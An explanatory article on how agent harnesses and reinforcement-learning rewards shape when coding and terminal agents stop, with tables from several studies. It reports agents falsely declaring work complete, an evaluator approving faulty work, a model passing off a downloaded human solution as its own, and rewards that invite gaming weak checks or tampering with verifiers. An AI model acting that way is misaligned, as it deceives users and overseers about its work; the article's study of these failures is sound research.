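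In March 2026, Anthropic published one engineer's account of a harness that keeps the builder agent from marking its own work as done. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a builder writes the software, and an evaluator opens the result in a browser and uses it as a person would. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. For one stage of building a program for making video games, which included a level editor, that agreement had 27 points.

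The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for the game program to a single agent. Its version looked plausible, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The game built with the full harness worked, but cost more than 20 times as much.

This engineering account compares one run of each system on one request, judged by someone who had built one of the two. The planner also turned the request into a 16-feature specification, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The single agent might have done better with the same specification, or with 20 times the budget.

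At first, the evaluator found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to revise its prompt several times before its judgements were reasonable, and even then it missed faults in deeply nested features. Still, making a separate evaluator strict was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

More rounds of criticism didn't always help. In related web design experiments, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which is another reason for a harness to keep old versions.

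The evaluator also became less useful as the model improved. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model handled reliably alone, but it still found large gaps on harder ones. When the harness built a music program in four hours for $124, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound.

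A judge can also look for problems that a score would miss. Hu and colleagues have GPT-6.1 Sol check each submission for violations of the instructions before the private tests begin. The judge rejected solutions from DeepSeek and Claude models that passed the visible tests but performed two steps of a calculation in the wrong order. It also caught Claude Opus 5.5 submitting parts of a human-made solution, downloaded from the internet, as its own.

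### Telling an agent that it may give up

The opposite kind of rule makes it easier to stop. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tried this with four open models in simulated households and text games. One method added an instruction to the prompt that allowed the agent to exit. The other asked the same model, after every step, a separate yes-or-no question about whether to end the run. These are the success rates and average number of steps on 134 household tasks, with an apparent limit of 40 steps:

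| Model | No exit rule | Exit instruction | Separate question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23%, 33 steps | 14%, 16 steps | 21%, 10 steps | 22%, 17 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76%, 19 steps | 61%, 14 steps | 70%, 13 steps | 81%, 17 steps |
| Mistral 7B | 21%, 35 steps | 15%, 24 steps | 11%, 25 steps | 17%, 33 steps |
| Mistral 24B | 58%, 26 steps | 31%, 17 steps | 57%, 21 steps | 57%, 26 steps |

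The losses, which Lu and colleagues describe as minor, were small for some combinations and large for others. With the separate question, the small Llama model used less than a third of the steps and lost only two points. The exit instruction nearly halved the success rate of the larger Mistral model. On a set of simulated science experiments, the separate question cut that model's success rate from 16% to 3%.

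The simulation ends a run automatically when the task succeeds, so permission to exit can't directly turn a failure into a success. The rise from 76% to 81% is six tasks and probably comes from chance or the changed prompt. All four models are now old, and their success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the trade-off is more likely to still apply. An exit rule that stops hopeless runs also stops some that would have succeeded, as do the monitors that abort runs.

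A harness can also block an unproductive action and let the run continue. In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller model to do this. It passes the agent's next command to the sandbox unless it has evidence from the history for rejecting it, such as the same command having already failed. With this controller, a Qwen agent solved 34% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 30% without it, and used 47% fewer tokens. The gain is only three tasks, and because the controller also shortens the history, blocked commands can't account for the whole reduction in tokens. Still, such a rule might have helped the agent with the failing installation command, whereas a stop hook would only have kept that agent going.

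### Goals and announced budgets

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can set a goal, and the harness keeps the agent working on it from turn to turn, up to a limit. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends this for tasks with a clear end point but an uncertain route to it, such as making a program faster or tracking down an intermittent fault. For a one-off edit, it recommends an ordinary prompt.

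Codex CLI added the /goal feature in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, explained that Codex loops until it judges the goal complete or uses up a token budget, and that the feature relies mainly on two prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. The agent therefore still judges its own work. The prompts remind it to check but give it no new information about what it may have missed.

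The reminder can also get lost when the harness summarizes a long history. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an early fault in which this step dropped the instructions for checking the goal. The agent could then treat passing tests as proof of success and mark the goal complete too soon. The proposed fix was to add the instructions back after each summary, which takes 500 to 1,000 tokens.

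Agents need a way to end goals that can't be achieved. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode*, lists an "unmet" state for an agent blocked by an outside obstacle. *Codex /goal Implementation*, by erbanku, may describe a different version. It includes no such state, and the agent can end a goal only by marking it complete. An agent with an impossible task would then have to work until the budget ran out, unless it falsely marked the goal complete.

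The harness can warn the agent about its budget. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example configuration in which the limit is 500,000 tokens and the harness reminds the agent of it every 50,000. Codex also tells the agent to wrap up when a goal's budget runs out. With a few minutes' warning, the slow agent in the log example might have restored the version that handled uncompressed logs and reported what was missing.

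*EdgeBench* includes a small trial that compares goals with the plain stop hook and with a "Ralph loop", which repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files and has it read a progress file. The trial covers 14 tasks, with up to three runs of each.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hook | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| Goal | 43.1 | 31.8 |
| Ralph loop | 43.4 | 27.6 |

The differences for GPT-5.5 are negligible. GPT-5.4 appears to benefit from goals, but about four-fifths of its gain comes from two of the 14 tasks, and it did worse with goals on six. The baseline already refuses to let the agent stop, so the trial compares ways of keeping an agent working and does not measure the value of doing so.

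### When a model thinks it is running out of room

An agent can stop too early because it estimates that its budget is nearly used up. Cognition encountered this when it moved its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition explains that the model broke its assumptions about how to build an agent. According to fischerafael's retelling in *The model that learned to worry*, the model took shortcuts and wrapped up early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise. Cognition's fix began with enabling a much larger context window of one million tokens.

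Anthropic saw the same behaviour, which it calls "context anxiety". Replacing the older history with a summary did not stop it, but a context reset did. In a reset, the harness starts a new agent with an empty history and a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This takes extra tokens and time, and the new agent has no record of the earlier work beyond what is in the file.

The behaviour largely disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Cognition now trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, according to Anthropic's promotional *Working at the frontier*. None of these accounts gives before-and-after rates of early stops, but two companies noticed the problem independently and both had a commercial reason to get it right.

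The episode makes it hard to predict what a countdown will do. An accurate countdown should help a model that misjudges its remaining budget, but a model that rushes whenever the end seems near could start rushing sooner. Developers would have to test each new model with and without the countdown.

### Which failures each rule trades for others

Because few of these trials looked for harm, much of the right-hand column below is inferred from how the rules work and from the earlier evidence on rechecking and repair.

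| Rule | Failure it can reduce | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every stop until the deadline | Early stops on open-ended work | Pointless rechecking; damage to finished work; wasted effort on impossible tasks |
| Refuse a stop only when a test fails | False completion claims | Timeouts on tasks the agent can't solve; attempts to exploit the test |
| Require evidence that a program can replay | Answers without support in the record | Runs that end with no answer |
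| Use a separate evaluator | Lenient self-grading | High cost; further changes to work that was good enough |
| Keep a feature list in a file | Stopping at partial progress | Missed requirements that are not on the list |
| Allow the agent to exit | Repetition loops and wasted steps | Giving up on tasks it could have solved |
| Block unproductive commands | Repetition loops | Missed successes when a retry would have worked |
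| Set a budget and announce it | Runaway costs; half-edited work at the deadline | Rushed endings |
| Reset the context | Rushed endings as the context fills | Repeated work and lost details |

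## Training on a pass-or-fail check of the final state

Training could change a bad habit that a harness rule has to correct in every run. Developers usually train tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores of its attempts. The simplest score is a binary reward, which is 1 if the end state passes every check and 0 otherwise.

### Learning from whole runs

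Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to repair software. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The current model attempts each task ten times.
2. A verifier runs the tests on each end state and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. The result is the run's "advantage".
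4. It adjusts the model so that everything the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in runs with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

If three of the ten runs pass, the average is 0.3, so each successful run has an advantage of +0.7 and each failed run has one of −0.3. The full method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign. If all ten runs pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

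On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults, the model's success rate rose from 11% to 39%. Ordinary training on successful runs had raised it to 20% before reinforcement learning began.

An older method, PPO, uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate the reward the agent can expect from each point in a run. The training program compares the actual result with that estimate instead of a group average.

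Either way, a single score at the end gives little information about which turns mattered. Suppose an agent repairs the log script by turn 9, rechecks it until turn 30 and passes. The group method gives the 21 turns of rechecking the same credit as the repair.

### What the reward depends on

An agent whose log script still fails on compressed files scores 0 whether it claims success or reports the failure, so the reward gives it no reason to be honest.

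The incentive is worse if the harness grades only work that the agent submits. An agent gets 0 if it withholds a doubtful repair, but submitting the repair gives it a small chance of getting 1. Golubev and colleagues observe that such a reward encourages an agent to submit "at any cost", and they would like agents to learn when to abstain.

How the training program handles runs that hit the limit largely determines whether the reward favours stopping early or late. For example, an agent might be on its last turn with work that has a 30% chance of passing.

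If the verifier grades every end state, the agent's expected reward is 0.3 whether or not it declares the work complete. The agent should continue while further work raises its chance of passing, but it has no reason to stop once further work is useless, because extra turns don't reduce its reward.

Suppose an agent on its last turn before the limit has a 30% chance of passing the check. If runs that hit the limit score 0, its expected score is 0.3 if it declares completion and 0 if it continues, so it should declare completion, however doubtful it is. The agent can have the same incentive on earlier turns if it doesn't know exactly where the limit is. If more work would raise its chance of passing to 40% but carries a 30% risk of hitting the limit first, the expected score from continuing is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, slightly less than from declaring completion now.

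The third option is to exclude from training any run that reaches the limit. Training then makes an agent less likely to repeat what it did in runs where it declared completion and failed, but it doesn't discourage the agent from repeating one command until the limit.

An invented group of ten runs shows how much the choice matters. Six runs end with a completion claim, and three of those pass. The limit ends the other four, one of which has already solved the task. The table gives the advantage of each kind of run, without dividing by the spread:

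| Treatment of runs that hit the limit | Finished and passed (3) | Finished and failed (3) | Hit the limit, work passes (1) | Hit the limit, work fails (3) | Total for the six finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade as they stand | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Half credit if the work passes | +0.65 | −0.35 | +0.15 | −0.35 | +0.9 |
| Score 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Drop entirely | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | none | 0 |
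| Count as 0 in the average, but don't learn from them | +0.7 | −0.3 | none | none | +1.2 |

The last column shows the net push towards declaring completion, the one thing all six finished runs have in common. Under the first treatment, it is positive only because the finished runs passed more often than the unfinished ones. If both kinds had passed equally often, it would be zero. When the program drops the unfinished runs, the total is always zero, so the model gets no general push towards finishing.

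The last row is a milder form of dropping, usually called masking. Runs that hit the limit produce no update of their own, but they lower the average, so finished runs look better by comparison. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a method for training research agents, keeps such runs in the average and masks them from the update. *Video-o3* (2026) does the same for a model that searches long videos, to avoid penalising runs that exceed the turn limit.

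### Putting a price on turns

A discount factor gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a reward that arrives *n* turns later is worth 0.99ⁿ as much. Twenty more turns reduce a success to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, of its value, so they increase the expected reward only if they multiply the chance of passing by more than 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

An agent with a 50% chance of passing would therefore need to raise it to 61% to justify another twenty turns. An agent above 82% should never take another twenty turns, even if they would make success certain. A success after 240 turns would be worth only 9% of an immediate one.

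Many agent developers avoid this pressure by not discounting rewards. *Thinking by Doing* (2025), for example, trains with PPO on whole runs and sets the discount factor to 1. The group method has no discount either if it gives every part of a run the same advantage.

Some developers penalize long runs directly. Golubev and colleagues apply no penalty until a run reaches a set number of turns, then increase it steadily to 1 at the turn limit. If the penalty began at turn 40 and the limit were 80, each further turn would subtract 0.025, and ten more turns would have to raise the chance of passing by 25 percentage points to offset the added penalty.

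This penalty also changes the ranking of failures. A loop that lasts until turn 80 scores −1, but a false completion claim on turn 20 scores 0, so an agent that is likely to fail scores higher by ending the run early. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a small coding agent and avoid this problem by penalising length only in runs that finish and succeed. Every failure then scores 0, however long it lasts.

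*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a reward for research agents that includes a bonus for completing the run itself and penalties for stalled reasoning. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes the opposite approach, relaxing penalties on long runs so that useful long strategies can develop.

### Time limits that the agent can't see

Researchers studied time limits in reinforcement learning well before language-model agents existed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits that exist only to make training practical.

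For the first kind, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump, it is trapped and loses 1 point on every remaining step. If the run lasts ten steps, the best plan is to wait for nine and jump on the last. An agent that can't tell which step it is on can do no better than never jumping.

A language-model agent can usually count the turns in its history, but the limit isn't in its context unless the harness puts it there. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough to work out how much time remains if the limit never changes. An agent trained under a fixed limit might therefore learn that limit without seeing it stated, and keep behaving as if it applied when later given more time.

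This could matter because developers often train agents with lower turn limits than they use in testing. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows 60 turns in training, to save computation, and 150 in testing. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows 150 turns in both and, after every turn, tells the agent how many remain.

For limits that exist only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend "bootstrapping". When the limit ends a run, the program adds an estimate of the reward the agent would still have earned, instead of counting that reward as zero. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for a million steps. A robot that could see a 300-step limit instead learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall over, which gained distance within the limit but would be disastrous if the run continued.

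With bootstrapping, a language-model agent's unfinished run would get a reward of about 0.4 if its estimated chance of success were 40%. The group method has no critic to make this estimate. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a separate model to predict the final reward of runs that it stops early, much as Yao and colleagues did with their scores at turn 40. Bootstrapping would avoid a known bias, but a bad estimate would distort the reward.

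### What happened when developers tried these treatments

Masking became well known among agent developers through Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent trained with the research group Agentica. The training program masks any run that reaches the step limit, the context limit or a 20-minute timeout, so the agent can earn a reward only by deliberately submitting its work.

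The developers use masking because an agent may solve a task without realising it and then edit unrelated files. If the final state still passes, grading the run without masking would reinforce those edits. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward. NVIDIA's published training recipe, *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, also filters over-long runs, with limits of 200 turns and one hour.

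Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding runs that exceed the context limit. In their experience, these runs often contain repetition loops. Discarding them removes the examples from which the model could learn that looping fails, so loops may become more common as training continues.

Some related evidence comes from models that answer in a single turn. *Part I* (2025) compared training techniques for reasoning and found that filtering over-long answers helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, models trained with the filter tended to write longer answers. This fits the concern that answers grow when training doesn't penalize length, though longer answers don't necessarily contain loops.

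The number of steps per run also rose during Together AI's training with masking, but more steps do not necessarily mean more useful work. *T1* (2026), a report on training terminal agents, describes a case in which average turns rose from 22 to 30 because faulty summaries made agents forget and repeat completed work.

Masking can also remove too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many useful attempts were long and regularly hit the length limit. Masking them discarded most of the data and left too few attempts in each group for their results to differ. The reward stopped improving, and the remedy was to raise the limit so that good attempts could finish.

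Scoring these runs as 0 has had mixed results. About 20% of the early runs in Song and colleagues' training hit a limit before the agent submitted anything, often while it was repeatedly writing and revising tests. The researchers later found that 24.3% of the unsubmitted work already solved the task, so about 5% of the early runs solved the task but scored 0.

The average reward fell and training collapsed, although by the earlier derivation these agents should have learned to submit in time. The derivation identifies the behaviour that would get the most reward, but a model has to try that behaviour often enough to learn it. When a correct repair scores 0 because the agent didn't submit it in time, training makes the actions that produced the repair less likely, as well as the failure to submit.

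Song and colleagues changed the program so that when a run hit the limit, it submitted whatever the agent had produced and gave half credit if that passed. Training became stable, and the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% after it. Kim and colleagues also give half credit and don't use masking. The agent still gets twice as much credit for submitting a passing solution before the limit, so it has a reason to finish.

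Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a strict rule in *Arctic-SWE*. It requires an explicit submission and gives 0 to any run that exhausts its turns or tokens. Their program also ends a run immediately with a score of 0 if the agent duplicates a tool call or writes one in an invalid format.

They tested this by training a small model repeatedly on the same 160 tasks. Training without the rule collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. With the rule, the success rate climbed to about 74% and began to fall only at the 42nd pass, when the model started producing badly formatted calls. Stricter format checks and corrections to the training software later raised the rate to 95.8%.

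The rule about duplicate calls may help explain why a score of 0 worked here. An agent stuck on the same installation command would fail within a few turns, instead of after a hundred turns that mixed good and bad actions. But Liu and colleagues introduced several rules at once, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of how they treated runs that hit the limit. The other reports don't isolate it either, because they differ in their models, tasks and time limits.

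### Generating terminal tasks to train on

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with reliable verifiers, and writing them by hand is slow. In January 2026, Gandhi and colleagues released Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks without human help. It works in four stages:

1. **Describe a task.** A language model receives a randomly chosen category, level of complexity and scenario, such as a data analyst processing a spreadsheet. It writes a request and a hidden section with the exact file contents and results that the tests will need.
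2. **Build the sandbox.** The model writes a definition of the container, along with tests that check whether the necessary files and programs are present. If these tests fail, it sees the errors and tries again, for up to three rounds.
3. **Write the completion tests.** These inspect the end state, for example to see whether a new file has the right contents. The system checks that they fail in the untouched sandbox.
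4. **Check that the task is solvable.** OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times, and the system keeps it if at least one attempt passes.

The check in stage 3 is especially important for stopping. If the tests passed at the start, an agent could earn full reward by declaring completion on its first turn, and training would reinforce immediate stopping. The check shows that doing nothing fails, but not that the tests reject every wrong solution. Stronger verifiers are meant to address this weakness.

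Stage 4 discards about half of the candidates and leaves the 3,255 tasks. A task that o3 solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing the filter, and one it solves 1% of the time has a 15% chance. The remaining tasks tend to be easy, with o3 solving about half of them on all 16 attempts.

Because of the filter, the agent also never trains on tasks known to be impossible, where it should report the obstacle and stop. Including such tasks wouldn't help with a binary reward, since every run would score 0. The reward also gives no credit for asking the user a question. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks resemble programming contests more than the vague requests people make in practice.

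On each turn during training, the agent either issues one command or signals that it is done. It is instructed to verify its solution before signaling. The run ends when the agent signals, or when it reaches 16 turns or 16,000 tokens. The final tests then determine the reward, even if the agent never signaled. Signaling earns no reward in itself, and there is no penalty for length.

### Higher scores on new tasks

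Gandhi and colleagues used PPO to train three small models, with 16 attempts at each task. The strongest, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had already learned from 15,000 example runs by a larger model. They tested all three on new tasks from their own system and on two outside sets:

| Model | New tasks from the same system | OpenThinker development set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
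| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 3.9% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with prior examples | 42.6% → 59.0% | 9.7% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The gains are large on new tasks from the same system but much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people wrote and the models never saw in training. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the best result is about six solved tasks instead of one. Qwen2.5 gained about one task, which could easily be chance.

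Size alone doesn't explain the low scores, since Kim and colleagues' later model has only 4 billion parameters and reached 31.1% on the same benchmark. That model started from a newer base model, was trained on software-engineering tasks, and had up to 150 turns in evaluation, compared with 64 for Gandhi and colleagues' agents.

### Loops and early endings after training

Gandhi and colleagues examined the Terminal-Bench tasks that their best model failed on all five attempts. There were 77 of these. Loops (39% of the failures) and running out of turns (26%) overlapped, so the table separates them:

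| What happened | Tasks | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, but not out of turns | 19 | 25% |
| Loop and out of turns | 11 | 14% |
| Out of turns without a loop | 9 | 12% |
| Ended early with a wrong solution | 38 | 49% |

After training on end states, this model still sometimes stopped too early and sometimes ran on without end. Many of the early stops were in specialised areas such as code-breaking and bioinformatics, where the model lacked knowledge. More turns might not have helped with those tasks, but the agent still left them unfinished.

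To study the loops, the researchers measured "command diversity", the number of different commands an agent issues after its first error divided by the total it issues after that error. The average was 0.49 in successful tasks (about ten different commands out of 20) and 0.18 in failures with loops (about four out of 20).

They suggest that successful agents explore other approaches after an error. That is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular, because the looping failures were selected for repeating commands. Long runs also tend to score lower, since the agent has more chances to rerun the same test. The measure also misses loops in which the commands vary, so an agent that retries a hopeless installation with a new option each time would score 1.

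The training conditions suggest some reasons why loops survive. On tasks that the model nearly always fails, which may be where loops are most common, the critic learns to predict a reward near 0. A loop that scores 0 is then no worse than predicted, so training does little to discourage it. The agent also trained with at most 16 turns, so it had no practice deciding what to do on turn 40.

Gandhi and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the model before training. Success rose after training, and loops and early endings remained, but the results don't show whether either became less common. An untrained model that fails nearly every task might loop far more often, or it might stop sooner.

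### Fewer timeouts, but not necessarily better stopping

Two later projects compared how often agents ran out of budget before and after training, or early and late in it. *ScienceIDE* (2026) trains agents on scientific software. The share of attempts that ran out of budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6% over one training run and from 34.1% to 23.8% over another. In the first run, the average attempt also shortened from 34.7 to 24.5 turns while the success score nearly doubled, so the agents seem to have learned to finish sooner.

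Kim and colleagues tested their model in a harness it had not trained in. The share of runs that reached the 150-turn limit fell from 31.6% to 9.8%, while the success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.4%. Their reward favours shorter runs, because it gives only half credit at the limit and penalises long successes. But the model also became more capable and may have needed fewer turns for that reason alone.

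The harness can matter as much as the training. In an earlier harness that required a special action to finish, about 96% of the untrained model's runs reached the turn limit, often without submitting anything. Kim and colleagues switched to a simpler harness that ends a run when the model replies without a tool call, and the success rate rose from 8.3% to 37.2% before any reinforcement learning.

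A fall in timeouts could also hide a rise in false completion claims. Kim and colleagues classify 7% of the trained model's failures as premature termination and 90.8% as gaps in reasoning, but they give no corresponding figures for the untrained model. A run classified as a gap in reasoning can also end with a bad decision to stop. In the rare failures after turn 80, the agent had usually understood the task and found the right files. It then submitted a repair it had already acknowledged was incomplete, often after deciding the task was too hard.

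## Training with partial credit and stronger checks

An agent that submits a nearly complete repair gets the same binary reward, 0, as one that never found the right file. On long tasks almost every run scores 0, so the group method often has no differences in reward to compare. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. If a model solves a task with probability *p* and attempts it *G* times, all attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts, that is 66% for *p* = 0.05 and 92% for *p* = 0.01.

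A single success helps, but the seven failures still get identical negative advantages, even if one of them was a single step from finishing.

### What partial credit rewards

Suppose a verifier makes ten checks, and three runs pass two, six and nine of them. A binary reward gives each run 0 because none passed all ten. If the reward is instead the share of checks passed, the average reward is 0.57 and the advantages are −0.37, +0.03 and +0.33, so the model learns to act more like the run that passed nine.

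That run also ended with one check failing. If the agent chose to stop there, training makes the stop more likely along with the useful work. Whether the agent would earn more by continuing depends on how the reward treats the last check. In this invented case, an agent that has passed nine checks has a 30% chance of passing the tenth if it tries, and a 10% chance of breaking four of the others:

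| Reward | Nine checks pass | All ten pass | Expected change from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a full pass, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.300 |
| Share of checks passed | 0.9 | 1 | −0.010 |
| Number of checks passed, divided by 20 | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| Half the share, plus 0.5 for a full pass | 0.45 | 1 | +0.145 |
| A quarter of the share, plus 1 for a full pass | 0.225 | 1.25 | +0.298 |

With a binary reward, the agent loses nothing by trying. With either of the next two rewards, it does slightly better by stopping at nine. A bonus for a full pass makes continuing worthwhile again, but only if the agent has a realistic chance of earning it, which in the fourth row means at least about 4%.

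Partial credit can also reward very little work. If four of the ten checks for the log script only test whether the output table exists and has the right columns, an agent can score 0.4 by writing an empty table.

### T1: a reward for every check passed

In September 2026, researchers at Tencent reported in *T1* that they had used partial credit to train a 122-billion-parameter model. They made 15,000 training tasks by repeatedly lengthening simpler ones. The process adds steps to a task's reference solution, then changes the sandbox, tests and instruction to match. It keeps the new task only if the longer solution passes the new tests in a fresh sandbox.

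The reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20. Tencent's researchers chose this over the share of checks passed because their harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1, although both are half of the checks. This choice makes sense if each check represents a similar amount of work, which the researchers say is only approximately true. There is no bonus for passing every check, so completing the median task, which has four checks, earns 0.2.

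| Benchmark | Original model | After training on example runs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks solved | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, tasks solved | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, average score | 18.9% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

(The last benchmark is the one with 46 tasks and a 90-minute limit by Li and colleagues.)

The gains are substantial, but it is unclear how much of them comes from partial credit. An earlier run with a binary reward reached only 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it also started from the original model, used different tasks and began with an untrained critic. The researchers acknowledge that they have no comparison that changes only the reward. The 64.0% score is also the best among versions tested every ten steps, so it is probably a little high.

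An agent could earn this reward by satisfying weak checks, so another language model screened the tasks and rejected any with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, or checks too weak to show that the goal had been met. This screening matters more than usual because the verifier runs inside the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering.

The measured benefit of screening is small, however. After 70 training steps, the model trained on screened tasks solved 61.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and one trained on a larger unscreened set solved 59.9%, a difference of less than two tasks out of 89. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, they scored 25.5% and 25.4%.

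### Longer runs after training

The T1 reward doesn't penalize extra turns, so an agent has a reason to continue as long as one more check might pass. In experiments with a smaller model, run length grew out of control, and runs still grew past 50 turns when the researchers subtracted a penalty for length. They therefore monitored run length closely when they trained the large model without a penalty. The average run length rose from 10.4 turns to about 21 and then levelled off.

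On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model averaged 31.5 turns before reinforcement learning and 94.4 after. Different turn limits may explain part of this increase. In two cases that *T1* examines closely, the limit was 100 turns before training and 500 after. But some of the extra turns were unproductive. On six tasks that it failed, the trained model worked for 164 to 473 turns before timing out, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks.

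The researchers don't give rates of early stops or loops before and after training. The two cases show one improvement of each kind:

- One task asked for a single file that works as both a Python and a C program. The earlier model wrote a correct file and stopped after 23 turns, but left a compiled test program in the same folder, so the verifier rejected the work. The trained model took 44 turns and deleted the extra file.
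- The other task required an old version of a graphics program, which the usual website no longer offered. The earlier model recognised this but kept retrying until its context overflowed. The trained model found another source and finished in 65 turns.

In the second case, the two models repeated commands at almost the same rate (6.5% and 7.0%), so counting repetitions would not have revealed the difference. Both cases were chosen because the trained model succeeded, so they can't show how often its stopping decisions improved.

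The training program may also have made it harder for the agent to learn when to end a long run. At each step, the program started 560 runs, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The slowest runs were therefore never rewarded for good late work or given a low score for wasted turns. This is similar to dropping runs that hit the limit, except that the cutoff depends on how quickly the other runs finish.

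### Tev: starting from the correct answer

Most task generators write a task first and then try to write tests for it. Tev, which Hu and colleagues presented in October 2026, works in the opposite direction. Its 1,170 environments cover seven areas of computing and mathematics. In one of them, the agent must turn six months of messy shop records into a clean database:

1. A program generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and transactions. It also plans which records to damage later, and how.
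2. It works out the stages of the job and which stages depend on others. For example, the agent must clean the product and customer tables before it can link transactions to them.
3. It writes the correct data to ordinary files and checks that it can recover the original data from them exactly.
4. It damages the files according to the plan, by duplicating some records and removing others, for example.
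5. It gives the agent the damaged files and an instruction, and keeps the correct data hidden for grading.

The damage is reversible by design, so the files always contain enough information to solve the task. Changing the starting number produces a new shop with different records and faults. A small version has 30 customers and a large one 480.

The program has the correct result of every stage, so it can measure progress after each turn. In the shop task, the progress score combines nine parts of the job, including the transaction table, the links between tables and the monthly totals. Each part earns no more credit than the lowest-scoring part it depends on, so correct totals earn nothing if the transactions they are based on are wrong. The score also falls when the agent damages finished work.

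This makes it hard for an agent to build up reward from easy checks. Hu and colleagues also test each environment with 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files with the right structure, and accept it only if all 14 score 0.

The reward is a quarter of the final progress score, plus 1 if the agent submits work that passes. A perfect database earns 1.25 if the agent submits it and 0.25 if the agent runs out of budget first. An incomplete database earns the same whether or not the agent submits it. The agent therefore has a strong reason to submit finished work, but still no reason to report honestly that it couldn't finish.

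### What Tev training changed

Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and tested it on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from an outside benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Given five attempts per task, the original model solved three tasks at least once and the trained model solved five, the same number as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The single-attempt success rate rose from 76.4% to 79.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0.

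A comparison with a smaller Qwen model gives better evidence for partial credit than T1 does, because the tasks stayed the same and only the way training used the score changed. The average score on the 18 tasks stayed at its pre-training level of 0.25 with a pass-or-fail reward and rose to 0.29 with the progress reward. Pass-or-fail training also used nearly twice as much computation per step, probably because the program had to discard and replace so many groups in which every run failed. The gain in score is small and comes from only 18 tasks.

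Basing the tests on the hidden correct data made little difference by itself. Training with a pass-or-fail reward gave an average score of 0.25 with those tests, compared with 0.24 when a language model wrote the tests from the files the agent could see.

Before training, the larger model ran out of context without submitting anything in 52% of its runs. Hu and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure after training, or compare rates of early stops or loops. They do show how eight runs by the trained model ended on one version of the shop task:

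- Five ran out of context with the database unfinished.
- Two submitted an incomplete database.
- One completed the database but never submitted it.

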